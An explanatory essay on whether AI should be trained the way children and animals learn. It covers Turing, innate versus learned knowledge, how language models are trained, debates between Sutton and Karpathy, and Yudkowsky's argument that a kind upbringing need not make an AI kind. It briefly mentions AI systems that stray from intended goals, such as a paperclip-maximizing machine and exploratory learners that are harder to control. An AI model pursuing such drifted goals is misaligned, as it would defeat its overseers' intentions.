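# Should AI be trained the way natural minds learn? Continuity and discontinuity between artificial and natural intelligence

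## How brains and AI systems come to know what they know

Animals, people and today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn much of what they can do. Researchers have disagreed since the first computers about whether machines should learn the way natural minds do. Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, made an early case that they should. In the paper that introduced his test for machine thought, he asked how anyone would write a program able to pass it. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would have needed fifty years to write it, even if they discarded nothing.

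Turing's alternative was to build a "child machine" and educate it. He divided the adult mind into its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer who copies an adult mind has to reproduce all of this at once, but one who copies a child's can leave most of the work to teachers. Turing compared the newborn brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so an experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose the next mutation instead of waiting for a helpful one to arise by chance.

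Turing accepted that the machine could not be taught exactly like a child. It would have no legs, so it could not be sent out to fill the coal scuttle, and the other children at school would laugh at it. This did not worry him much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education needs only some means of two-way communication. He was more worried that rewards and punishments carry so little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end, so a teacher also needs language. Turing also warned that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) see this as an early warning of a central difficulty of modern AI.

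### How a human mind forms

Turing's "initial state" is the product of a long history. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019) describes two nested processes. The outer one, evolution, runs over generations and changes the genome according to how many offspring each individual leaves. The inner one, learning, runs within a single life and can change the connections between brain cells directly. Evolution changes those connections only indirectly, because the genome holds rules for wiring a brain and is far too small to hold the finished wiring diagram. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* makes the same distinction, noting that the animals of one generation together go through many billions of learning steps before they die.

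A brain's innate machinery is the set of drives, reflexes and learning rules that evolution built into it before any experience. In many species, this machinery accounts for most behavior. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a spider can build a web soon after birth, a whale can swim and a monkey fears snakes. Deer mice provide a cleaner test because different species dig burrows of different length and complexity. When researchers gave the pups of one species to foster mothers of another, the pups grew up to dig like their biological parents.

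Zador imagines two species that reach the same adult performance. One starts life at 98 percent of it, while the other starts at 50 percent and needs a month of learning to catch up. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning can be the better strategy when surroundings change quickly or differ from place to place. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but its genes can't encode where this year's fruit is, so it has to learn that.

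Innate and learned knowledge are hard to separate in practice. Rats have "place cells", brain cells that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. A young rat forms a map with these cells the first time it explores open ground outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the content of each map comes from the place itself. Similarly, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight, but have to learn which face belongs to whom.

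Children learn from birth, in several ways at once. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives the example of a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions, or stop and imagine what it could do. Some of this learning needs no action. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces and lost that ability with monkeys. But they learn to walk by trying and falling over, and they roll and crawl first rather than starting by imitating the adults around them.

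### How an AI assistant forms

Today's AI assistants are built on language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength, and a large model has many billions of weights. Before training, the weights are random, and the philosopher Daniel Rothschild notes in *The New Associationism* (2026) that a network in this state cannot do anything useful. But engineers have already chosen the network's architecture, meaning which units connect to which and how signals combine, and this affects what it can learn.

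In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the network processes a very large body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes an error score, called the loss. The usual loss for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct token. If the text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and the network gave "mat" a probability of 10 percent, the loss for that word is about 2.3. At 50 percent it would be about 0.7, and at 100 percent, zero.

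Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight *w*, calculus gives the slope of the loss *L*: how fast *L* would rise if *w* grew slightly. The program then moves every weight a small step downhill:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes together by working backward through the layers. The program repeats this process a great many times, each time with the next batch of text. Llama 3, a model that Meta released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, according to Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy*, a 2025 interview with the AI researcher. Nobody programs in any grammar. The model learns to translate, summarize and hold a conversation through the prediction task, and Rothschild calls this one of the more startling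 discoveries in the field.

Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage at the end of pre-training or just after it. The network usually still learns to predict the next token, but the developers select or write the documents for this stage, such as more mathematics and code, or descriptions of how an assistant should behave.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It often begins with people or other models writing good replies to sample requests. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reproduce these demonstrations. Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces its own attempts, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. The score may come from a second network that has learned which answers human raters prefer, from an AI model that applies written principles, or from an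 automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

Turing's complaint that rewards convey little information applies here. A demonstration specifies every token of a good reply, but a reward may be a single number for thousands of tokens of work. Karpathy told Patel about an early project of his at OpenAI that tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Starting from almost nothing, the agent pressed keys haphazardly and earned rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now train such agents by starting with a language model, which already produces sensible attempts, and rewarding the better ones.

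Developers mostly stop adjusting the assistant's weights once it is in use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that "their weights never change." The model can still use its context, the text it is processing, which may include the conversation so far, a document, or notes saved from earlier sessions. Karpathy compares the context to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel roughly estimates that a mid-sized Llama 3 model stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of pre-training, and about 320 kilobytes of temporary activity for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. That activity does not alter the weights. Developers normally change the weights by training a new version, although Dupoux and colleagues list a growing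 body of research on models that adapt while in use.

### The two side by side

| | Human child | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A brain that grew by genetic wiring rules, with reflexes, preferences and ways of learning in place | Random weights in an architecture that engineers chose |
| Amount and kind of data | Years of sight, sound, touch and speech, with far fewer words than a language model processes | Trillions of tokens of text, often with images or sound, then demonstrations and scored attempts |
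| Who chooses the data | The child, by looking, reaching and asking, along with parents and teachers | Mostly the developers |
| Role of action | Present from birth | Absent from pre-training, central to reinforcement learning |
| Learning after deployment | Continues for life, with no separate moment of deployment | Weights mostly fixed, with temporary adaptation to the context |

It is unclear which part of a child's history pre-training corresponds to in the first row, because a newborn has all of evolution behind it and a randomly initialized network does not. Zador thinks pre-training has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for some network training as "supervised learning". Karpathy calls pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can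 work. Patel objected that evolution passes on a method for finding knowledge but very little knowledge itself. Karpathy granted that the point was subtle. He thinks pre-training both fills the network with facts and builds general circuits for picking up patterns from the context. He would like to keep the circuits and remove many of the facts.

Dupoux and colleagues instead compare evolution to the research community, which tries out designs, publishes them and keeps what works. Turing similarly put the experimenter in the place of natural selection.

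Training on 15 trillion tokens is extremely inefficient if pre-training corresponds only to childhood. The number seems much less surprising if pre-training also stands in for hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and in that case it is not fair to compare it with what one child hears.

### Two views of the difference

The continuity view holds that artificial and natural intelligence differ in degree or in substrate (the material that a mind or program runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips), but not in kind. Its supporters differ on what they mean by "continuous", but many conclude that AI should learn as animals do. Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, another 2025 interview, that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Animals act, observe the results and adjust, and he wants machines to do this for as long as they are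 in use. Dupoux and colleagues also take children and animals as their guide, though they do not insist on copying them in full. Zador, who wrote before the present generation of language models, argued that a machine meant to match human abilities closely will need a structure like the brain's. He answered the familiar objection that airplanes fly without being much like birds by pointing out that an airplane cannot dive into water for a fish.

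According to the discontinuity view, artificial systems differ from natural minds in ways that matter for how people should train and test them. "We're not building animals," Karpathy told Patel. Animals come from evolution, while language models come from imitating what people have put on the internet, so he prefers to call the models ghosts or spirits, a different kind of intelligence with a different starting point. Rothschild lists further differences: the models train on far more data than any person meets, their learning algorithms have no known biological counterpart, and they fail in ways that people do not. Still, Rothschild treats AI as a provisional model of human learning, and Karpathy would like the models to become somewhat more animal-like. On the discontinuity view, a method's success with children or animals is at most a reason to try it on AI systems, and people still need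 evidence that it works on them.

Both camps could largely accept the table above. Sutton sees the right-hand column as a list of faults, while Karpathy sees it as a workable way to build something other than a natural mind.

The dispute so far has been about how to make a system learn well, but it also comes up over alignment, the problem of giving a system good values and keeping its behavior in line with them. Drechsler and Plump contrast Turing's child machine with current training, in which a model acquires broad abilities first and gets most of its training in how to behave later. They take up "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues to teach values alongside knowledge from the first token of training, using text that reads like one individual's experience and comes in a deliberate order. The hope is that a model will absorb values more deeply if it learns them early.

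Some writers on AI risk base a more pessimistic forecast on human evolution. They point out that human abilities rose sharply in a very short stretch of evolutionary time, and they expect AI systems to make a similar leap during training. Pope rejects the comparison, arguing that the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

A person can also hold one view about ability and the other about alignment. Dupoux and colleagues want machines to learn more as animals do, but they acknowledge that this could make the machines harder to control, because a system free to explore is harder to keep to its intended goals. They note that animals act on internal signals such as curiosity and the urge to play, which worked well enough for reproduction in the past but can also lead to addiction and self-harm. An artificial learner with similar drives might go wrong in the same way.

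## What "continuous" can mean, and what follows for training

Sutton wants machines to learn as squirrels do. A philosopher who thinks that a mind could run on silicon may have no opinion about squirrels at all. Both can call artificial and natural intelligence "continuous", but they mean different things by it, and each could reject the other's claim. The word covers at least five claims:

- The substrate claim: intelligence can run on any suitable material, and neurons are only one such material.
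- The scale claim: every mind, natural or artificial, has a place on one scale of ability.
- The algorithm claim: artificial and natural systems solve a given problem by the same steps.
- The representation claim: they encode what they know in the same internal patterns.
- The process claim: they acquire their abilities in the same kind of way, for example by trial and error, by imitation or through evolution.

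Only the process claim is about training. Getting from any of the others to a training method requires a further argument.

### Minds in different materials

The substrate claim comes from a dispute about pain. Some mid-twentieth-century philosophers believed that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and even octopuses all seem able to feel pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, the theory would then require all these animals to share one physical-chemical state that occurs exactly when they are in pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly false because their nervous systems differ so much. He proposed multiple realizability instead, the view that different physical states can realize the same mental state, meaning that each can do its job.

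Many philosophers later adopted functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. On this theory, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to the belief that one is hurt, the wish for it to stop, and crying out. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor pointed out that we define ordinary things like mousetraps the same way. A spring on a board and a box with a door can both be mousetraps because both catch mice.

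Putnam also mentioned robots and Martians full of green slime, but these only bear on whether different bodies could realize the same state. Octopuses exist, so they bear on whether different bodies actually do. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, offers another possible case from nature: people have memories because of the hippocampus, and bees because of structures called mushroom bodies. The example suggests that memory does not need one particular anatomy, but since both structures are nerve tissue, it leaves open whether memory needs nerve cells.

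The case for silicon is strongest for computation. *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A function is multiply realizable if there are many ways to implement it, and substrate-independent if it does not depend on a specific structure, material or medium. Computation has both properties. Working AI systems have shown that silicon can support abilities such as translating, writing software and playing chess, but they have not shown whether it can support pain.

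David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain might be one physical state in humans and another in mollusks. He compared this to a lottery. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 contradict each other, but the contradiction disappears once someone adds "this week" to one number and "last week" to the other. If Lewis is right, a discovery about how pain works in people may not hold for the state called pain in an octopus.

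Jaegwon Kim noted that neuroscientists assume a good deal of continuity in neural mechanisms from one species to another. Animals inherited much of this machinery from common ancestors, so studying squirrels is a reasonable way to learn about people. Common descent gives us no such reason to assume continuity between either of them and a language model.

### One scale for every mind

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the scale claim into a formula. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a maze or a board game. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent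 answers with an action, and the exchange continues. The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set *E*.

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. *E* contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so *V*(π, μ) lies between 0 and 1.

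*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because no much shorter program can print it. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives the environment a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity.

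Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. For example, someone taking an intelligence test may have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4, then gives 58. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, perhaps without noticing.

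The weights have a large effect on the ranking. An agent that earns 0.9 in an environment of 20 bits and nothing elsewhere scores 0.9 divided by about a million. Another that earns only 0.1 in an environment of 5 bits scores 0.1 divided by 32, which is more than 3,000 times as much. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would therefore score very low. It played chess superbly but could do nothing else, and chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation.

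AIXI is at the top of the scale. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, and no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specializes in signals from human senses, so a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

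Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute *K* in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes the measure hard to turn into a practical test. *K* also depends on the choice of a reference computer. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for reasonable choices, but a shift of only 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

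A single scale has critics in biology too. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, complain that psychologists who compare species look for human abilities, such as planning and self-control, and call them "advanced". Biologists rarely speak of advanced metabolism or higher locomotion. Crows with impressive abilities may be called "feathered apes", which makes primates the standard of comparison. Legg and Hutter avoid this bias by counting all computable environments, but their approach leaves out bodies and senses, which Barton and Barrett regard as part of cognition.

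Even if everyone accepted the scale, nobody could infer a training method from an agent's score, because the formula has no term for how the agent works. Legg and Hutter treat the agent as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, given everything that has happened so far, and they say that a human pushing buttons on a keyboard would qualify. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one learned everything it does and an engineer programmed the other.

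### The same task by different means

The algorithm claim concerns what happens between input and output. The usual framework for it comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four levels at which to describe a nervous system, and his better-known later version has three. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

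Suppose two machines add 47 and 38. One works column by column. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. The other starts at 47 and counts up 38 times. Both get 85, and both will pass any test that checks only answers. But they use different algorithms, and timing them would show this, because the column machine slows down as the numbers get more digits, while the counting machine slows down as they get bigger. An engineer could build either machine from silicon or brass. The column machine could also store its numbers in binary instead of decimal and carry the same way, so the same general procedure does not require the same representation.

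The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science connects this to multiple realizability, meaning that a description at one of Marr's levels can be realized in more than one way at the level below. Different materials can run the same algorithm, and different algorithms can perform the same task. Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, adds that knowing the task still narrows down the possible algorithms. For example, a program that sorts numbers must use some sorting algorithm, and how its running time grows with the length of the list may show which one.

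Love also describes a study in which he and his colleagues compared two models of how people learn categories. A prototype model compares each new item with an average member of the category, and an exemplar model compares it with remembered individual members. Both models fitted people's answers equally well, but brain scans supported the exemplar model, because changes in the brain tracked changes in that model's internal state more closely. When two systems give the same answers, evidence for the algorithm claim may therefore have to come from inside the system.

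Marr gave a reason to expect brains and computers to use different algorithms. He thought the problem determines what a system has to compute, but that the choice of algorithm also depends on the available mechanisms. Brains and chips offer different mechanisms, so the same problem might have one good algorithm for a brain and another for a chip, though some problems may leave so little choice that both end up with the same one.

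The representation claim needs a standard of sameness, because the units in a network are not brain cells. A common approach is to compare relations. By this standard, two systems represent animals alike if, in both, the pattern for "dog" is closer to the pattern for "wolf" than to the pattern for "trout". *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 review, asks whether the similarity between language models and people is limited to their behavior or extends to their internal computations. Only measurements of brains and networks can answer that, and the fact that people and models can both hold a conversation is not enough.

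The same is true of living things, as octopuses show. Their lineage separated from that of vertebrates almost 550 million years ago, according to *On the importance of integrating comparative anatomy and One Health perspectives*. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a ferret's brain, but *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods* describes a very different layout, with a large brain between the eyes and a neural cord in every arm. Most of the neurons are in the arms. Octopuses can still learn, though slowly, to get through a maze or unscrew a jar lid for a reward. Their eyes also work much as vertebrate eyes do, but by different physiological means, according to *The Current State of Cephalopod Science*.

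An octopus and a person can do some of the same things with very different nervous systems. They also broadly share a process, since evolution and then lifetime learning shaped both. Even a shared process does not guarantee that two minds will be alike inside.

A Go program can also differ from a human player in its learning process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started with the rules and learned by playing millions of games against itself, without studying any human games. A professional player learns from teachers, books and the games of earlier masters. Go ratings depend on wins and losses, so the program and the professional fit on one scale, and the program ranks higher. The substrate claim and the scale claim are both true of this pair, as far as Go is concerned, but neither describes how the program or the professional learned.

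If we describe the process loosely enough, the program and the professional share it, because both played, lost and adjusted. Rothschild deliberately works at this abstract level. He grants Sutton that supervised learning, in which a learner gets labeled examples of correct answers, does not literally occur in nature. But he thinks animals may turn the problems they face into something with the same structure, by finding or constructing signals that correct their guesses. This claim about structure could be true even though the brain has no known counterpart to backpropagation. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) cites work suggesting that predictive coding may approximate backpropagation.

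A looser description of learning makes the process claim more likely to be true but gives less guidance for training. "Adjust gradually in response to errors" fits nearly everything AI developers already do. Rothschild himself warns that almost any learning problem can count as supervised in a trivial sense, so he looks for cases where the correcting signal is precise enough to make a system learn in practice. The way a parent raises a child or a squirrel learns about trees is far more specific than gradual adjustment to errors.

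### The argument from likeness to method

In his argument from continuity, Sutton told Patel that people are animals, and that what they share with other animals is more interesting than what sets them apart. Animals get no examples of desired behavior, he said ("Squirrels don't go to school"), so he concluded that machines should learn as animals do. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (2017) makes a similar case for building synthetic brains with the same special-purpose computing machinery as real ones. It calls this recipe simple "in a way", but hard to follow while so much about real brains remains unknown.

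With all its steps written out, the argument about training is as follows:

1. Artificial and natural intelligence are the same kind of thing.
2. Natural intelligence comes from a certain process.
3. The best way to get the same kind of result is to use the same kind of process.
4. So developers should train AI by that process.

Premise 1 could mean any of the five claims. If it means that minds can run on silicon or that they fit on one scale, it may well be true, but AlphaGo Zero shows that this implies little about training. If it means that AI systems already learn as animals do, there is nothing to reform. Sutton certainly doesn't mean that, since his objection to language models is that they learn in the wrong way. The algorithm and representation claims would support his argument better. If a network and a brain used the same learning algorithm on similar internal patterns, there would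 be some reason to expect the same experience to affect both similarly. But that has to be true of the particular network, and a general belief that intelligence is one kind of thing does not establish it.

People who accept premise 2 disagree about which process it refers to. Sutton means trial and error and learning to predict, within one animal's life. Karpathy disagrees that animals learn this way, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He says they depend on an outer loop of evolution and use reinforcement learning only for things like motor skills. Thezvi thinks people use reinforcement learning on intellectual tasks too, but he offers only weak evidence, which is that he predicts himself and others better when he assumes it.

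Even a settled answer about continuity would leave open which parts of childhood to copy in training. Childhood includes play, conversation and correction, but also sleep, measles and losing milk teeth, and nobody proposes to copy all of it. Any selection relies on a theory about which parts produce intelligence, and that theory requires its own evidence.

### Birds and airplanes

Premise 3 is a general rule about getting the same result, so we can test it on a case outside AI. The usual example is flight. Poole and Mackworth's *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, part of an AI textbook, describes two ways to study it. A researcher could examine birds, bats and insects, conclude that flying requires flapping wings covered in feathers or membrane, and test the idea by strapping on feathers and jumping. Or the researcher could look for the principles of flight and build machines that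 use them, even if the machines have only flight in common with the animals. The second approach led to airplanes and a better understanding of aerodynamics.

This is enough to refute premise 3 as a universal rule. People usually compare the designs of birds and airplanes, since airplane wings don't flap, but the processes that produced flight differ even more. Birds fly because of millions of years of natural selection and, in many species, some practice after leaving the nest, while people developed airplanes through calculation, wind tunnels and test flights. Karpathy applied the comparison to AI in his 2025 essay "Animals vs Ghosts", which *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* describes as a response to Sutton's interview. He thought it possible that his "ghosts" are to animals as planes are to birds.

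Zador's reply, that an airplane cannot dive into water for a fish, limits what the comparison proves. Whether an airplane achieves "the same kind of result" as a bird depends on how many of the bird's abilities we want. An airplane stays in the air as well as a bird and carries more freight, but it can't land on a twig. Someone who wants all of a bird's abilities in one small machine may well end up copying more of the bird. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for a target close to a complete natural mind, with all its habits and weaknesses, than for one such as proving theorems or writing code.

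A complete natural mind may not be a desirable goal for AI. Dietrich and colleagues think the field has confused human intelligence with human psychology. A machine with a human-like psychology could probably suffer and fear death, so they consider it immoral to build one out of curiosity or to do unpleasant work. They add that there are already plenty of humans. They would rather have AI systems that make up for human weaknesses and work well with people. A close copy of a person would be a poor choice for that purpose, even if an upbringing were the best way to produce one.

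Engineers have freedoms that evolution lacks. *The Challenges of Inferring Organic Function from Structure* points out that no history constrains an engineer's design, and that most artifacts, like a toaster, have only one or a few main jobs. Organisms have to do many things with inherited parts. A bird's wing must grow from an embryo and fold away when the bird walks. Children face similar constraints, since they have to eat and sleep while they learn and cannot copy what a sibling knows into their own brains. Some features of human learning may be good solutions to the problem of learning, while others may be ways of coping with having a body, and we can't tell which are which by studying children alone.

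One difference between flight and intelligence favors imitating nature. Aircraft builders could work out principles of lift and stability and test them on small models. No comparable theory of intelligence exists, and Dietrich and colleagues say that nobody knows how human intelligence works, either as algorithms or in the nerve cells. Without a theory, a working example is more useful, but it is also harder to copy because the copier cannot tell which features are essential. Flight shows that the same result does not require the same process, but it does not show that AI developers will find a better process than nature's.

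The substrate claim also weakens premise 3. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, so its material doesn't matter. Usually its history doesn't either: if two systems are in states that do the same job, they are in the same mental state, even if one had a childhood and the other was manufactured. Someone who argues that "minds can run on anything, so machines need a childhood" is relying on a theory that removes one of the main reasons to insist on a childhood. The theory answers the objection that a mind with a different past could not be a real mind, but it doesn't prove that other routes to a mind are practical.

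Some people who want AI to be more like living things have noticed this and attack functionalism. *Mind the matter* argues that AI research took its methods from functionalism, which let philosophers separate cognition from its material basis, and that this has harmed the field. It prefers AI inspired by living matter. This position is more consistent than arguing for imitation on the grounds that the material makes no difference, but it gives up that claim.

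### What natural minds do support

Weaker arguments from nature survive these objections, including one that treats natural minds as an existence proof. Brains are physical systems that can keep learning for decades without losing most of what they knew, and they use very little power. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. The human brain uses about as much power, which is evidence that such a mind is physically possible.

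An existence proof supports an aim, though, and gives little evidence about the method. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an airplane, but people were wrong to conclude that they should fly by flapping. The proof also depends on the substrate claim, because silicon chips might not be able to do what nerve cells can do on 20 watts.

Nature is also a source of ideas. In *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons*, Crair (2025) describes how the psychologist B. F. Skinner used food rewards during the Second World War to train pigeons to peck at targets on aerial photographs. He planned to put them in the nose of a warhead, where they would steer it by pecking at a live image of the target. The military never used them. Skinner said he chose pigeons because they were practical and because a pigeon "can be made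 into a machine". Crair presents this research as an overlooked forerunner of AI. Reinforcement learning uses the same basic idea of reward.

An idea's origin in natural learning is a reason to try it on machines, but doesn't show that it will work there. Developers kept reinforcement learning because programs that used it improved. Even a very loose borrowing can succeed. Dietrich and colleagues note that the neural networks of the 1980s did not draw on the neuroscience of that decade, but used simplified neurons based on a model from 1943.

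Love would go further and drop the term "biologically plausible" as praise for a model. He considers the term empty unless someone names the biological findings the model should explain and compares the model with its rivals on those findings. The same discipline would help with training. "Children learn this way" becomes useful once someone says which feature of childhood is supposed to help, what it should improve, and how well a system does without it.

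A third argument concerns values. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes "model raising", which means teaching values from the start of training. To motivate this, the paper notes in a footnote that humans are the only examples anyone has of aligning an organism with general intelligence, though it also warns against relying too much on human analogies. The point deserves some weight because most people grow up to care about others to some degree, and no other general intelligence has a comparable record.

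All the evidence about human upbringing comes from learners with the same kind of brain. Parents and schools differ, but every child has innate human dispositions, such as attachment to caregivers, distress at being left out, and an interest in faces. Comparing upbringings can show which work better for humans, but not how much of the result would remain in a learner without those dispositions. Many cruel people also had ordinary childhoods. The human record justifies testing features of upbringing on AI systems, but it gives little basis for predicting that they will work.

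### The same standard for differences

People who stress the differences between AI and natural minds can make the same mistake in reverse. Their argument would be that AI systems are a different kind of thing, that children's and animals' ways of learning suit children and animals, and that different kinds of things need different methods, so AI needs its own. The third step fails just as it did before. The same set of sums can test a brass adding machine and a silicon one, even though the machines are very different.

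A difference between natural and artificial learners supports a separate training method only if it changes how they generalize, meaning what they do in cases the training did not cover. Suppose a child and a neural network both learn the word "cow" from photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If only the child then recognizes a cow on a beach, the same photographs have taught them different things, and the network needs different ones. If both recognize it, their differences have not mattered for this purpose. Similarly, a difference justifies a separate test only if it changes what the test measures. A high exam score is evidence of understanding for a student who has never seen the questions, but it may be evidence of memory for a model whose pre-training data included the answers.

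Material alone meets neither condition. If a program gives the same outputs on two kinds of chip, its training generalizes the same way on both. The amount of data, the starting state and the form of the feedback are much better candidates, but we still need evidence that each one affects how training generalizes.

Karpathy is "very hesitant to take inspiration" from brains, as Willison quotes him, because they have a different origin. That difference is a reason for caution, but it is a reason for different methods only if it still affects what a model learns after a great deal of training. Karpathy's argument doesn't show that it does, and he leaves the question open. In a passage of his essay quoted in lnebres's *Speaking with ghosts*, he thinks further tuning may narrow the gap, but he considers it just as possible that the models will move further away and stay different permanently.

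Sutton relies on differences too, although he argues for continuity. He told Patel that language models have no goals, because predicting the next token does not change the world, and that they will not be surprised by anything that happens to them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accuses him of essentialism, which means claiming that a model can never do something because it lacks an essential property, even when people point to models doing it.

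The charge is fair where Sutton's claims depend on what counts as a "real" goal. It is less fair to his remark about surprise, which restates his complaint about fixed weights. Patel replied that models do change course within a conversation, for instance when one drops a wrong approach halfway through a math problem and starts again. A developer could test whether such changes last beyond the conversation by correcting a model's mistake and then giving it a related problem, first in the same conversation and then in a new one with no notes carried over. If the correction helps only in the same conversation, as we should expect with fixed weights and no saved notes, Sutton has found a difference that matters for training.

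## Why the same upbringing may not work on a different learner

A loving home seems to help children grow up kind, so people often suggest raising an AI in one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the idea in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a science-fiction show he had heard described. The heroes capture an alien ship that can fly through asteroids by dematerializing. Their captain pries off the lever that controls this and carries it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialize too.

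A lever taken off the alien ship would do nothing. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake about minds because they can see the levers move but can't see the machinery, which never changes. We notice the effects of praise and scolding because these differ from home to home, but we overlook the innate machinery that responds to them because nearly every child has it.

### Fur coats and kind parents

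Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather because their genes equip them to respond to it. An animal that grows thick fur in every climate needs only genes for fur. One that grows it only in the cold also needs a way to sense cold and a link between that sense and fur growth, so the conditional response takes more built-in complexity. Another species without this machinery may grow no extra fur in the same cold.

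Yudkowsky thinks kindness works in a similar way. People who deal with each other repeatedly do well to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, so evolution may have given children an innate tendency to do both. He adds that children don't simply copy what is around them. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages with no proper grammar end up speaking a creole, which has one. The Soviet Union used posters and childhood indoctrination to try to raise selfless workers, but it failed. Yudkowsky thinks this is because human children have no innate selfless response for such an upbringing to trigger.

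He concludes that it would be easier to program a machine to be nice unconditionally than to become nice if it has kind but strict parents, so programmers who can't do the first can't do the second. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would still have that goal after a happy childhood.

The Soviet example is weak evidence, since there was no comparison group and Soviet adults had many other reasons not to be selfless. Animals provide a better test. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, notes in *Two paths forward* that people have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in human families, with affection and firm boundaries, and that this often ends in serious injuries. These are anecdotes, but they involve roughly the same upbringing as a human child's, with a different learner. The deer mice that grew up with foster parents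 but still dug like their biological parents are similar evidence.

The fur-coat argument applies only to responses that evolution had to build one at a time. A general learner can also acquire conditional responses that no gene describes, such as taking an umbrella when it looks like rain. The argument proves that a learner needs some built-in machinery before its surroundings can teach it anything, but not that this machinery must be specific to parents and children.

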